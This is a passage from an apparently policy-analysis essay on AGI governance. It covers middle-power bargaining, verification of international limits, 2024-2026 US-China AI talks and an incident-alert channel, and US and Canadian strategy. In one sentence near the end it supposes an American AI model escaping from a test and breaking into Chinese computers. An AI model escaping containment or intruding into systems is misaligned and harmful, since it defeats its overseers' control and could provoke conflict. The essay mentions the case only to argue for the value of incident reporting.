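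A coalition might have more influence as a supplier, since the chip industry depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML and memory chips from South Korea. The members could ask for guaranteed access to American models in return for reliable supplies. But the Netherlands and South Korea would be putting their most valuable exporters at risk for the whole coalition's benefit, so each might prefer to make its own deal with Washington.

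The most ambitious alternative is for governments to agree on limits, such as compulsory safety tests or a temporary ban on building AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that rivals cooperated during the Cold War. They think an AI agreement would need ways to verify compliance and penalties strong enough to deter cheating, but they find few concrete proposals for the penalties. Inspectors could monitor large data centres but could not easily detect improvements in algorithms.

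Political leaders may also lack the motivation to control AGI. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* argues that leaders feel less urgency to control information technologies because the harm is intangible, especially if controls would mean giving up a national advantage. The main nuclear treaties came after Hiroshima and the Cuban missile crisis, and with AGI there might be no such warning before it was too late.

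### Talks between the United States and China

The American and Chinese governments have discussed accidents, testing and military use, but have not agreed on any limit to how capable AI may become. They first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents agreed that humans should always control nuclear weapons, as Xiao and colleagues recount in a collection from Tsinghua University. In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue between their governments.

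The first session of the US-China dialogue on AI took place in September as part of the regular trade negotiations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. The talks did not cover chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

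When Xi visited Washington later that week, he and Trump agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House said they also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "AI", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese account in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) still uses "artificial intelligence". *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

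EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements did not explain who would run the channel, which incidents would count as serious, or what should happen after an alert. Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a Chinese commentary account, wanted the next round of talks to define major risks and set deadlines for reporting them.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but it is vaguer, because even a person who approves a list of targets in a few seconds is "involved" in the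 decision. Neither side has explained how the agreement will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails" but does not specify them. It is unclear whether the separate round of AI talks planned for November took place. The two leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

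Washington is competing while it negotiates. It tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and AsiaOne reports that Bessent sees keeping the lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The incident channel could still be valuable. If an American model escaped from a test and broke into Chinese computers, a quick message might stop Beijing from treating the accident as an attack.

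### The United States and Canada

The United States has the resources to race, with most of the world's AI computing power and companies that already lead without a government crash programme. Such a programme might add some months to that lead, but it would also give China a reason to start its own and leave less time for safety tests. The United States would probably gain more by protecting model weights from theft, keeping its advantage in chips and using part of its lead to make AI safer. Good evidence of a Chinese crash programme would strengthen the case for racing.

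Canada cannot race to be first on its own, because its public computing programme is tiny compared with American investment. It would be behind whether or not the first country gained a lasting lead, so it does better to concentrate on adopting AI. It can protect itself by keeping open-weight models on Canadian machines, supporting people who know how to adapt them, and joining other middle powers to bargain for access.

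Canada also has a strong interest in what the superpowers do. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a Canadian workshop report, warns that countries that adopt AI too slowly may decline relative to others, and that competition between AI superpowers could cause a war. Canada can do something about the risk of decline by itself, but to reduce the risk of war it needs the United States and China to agree to limits, and it has little to offer either in return.
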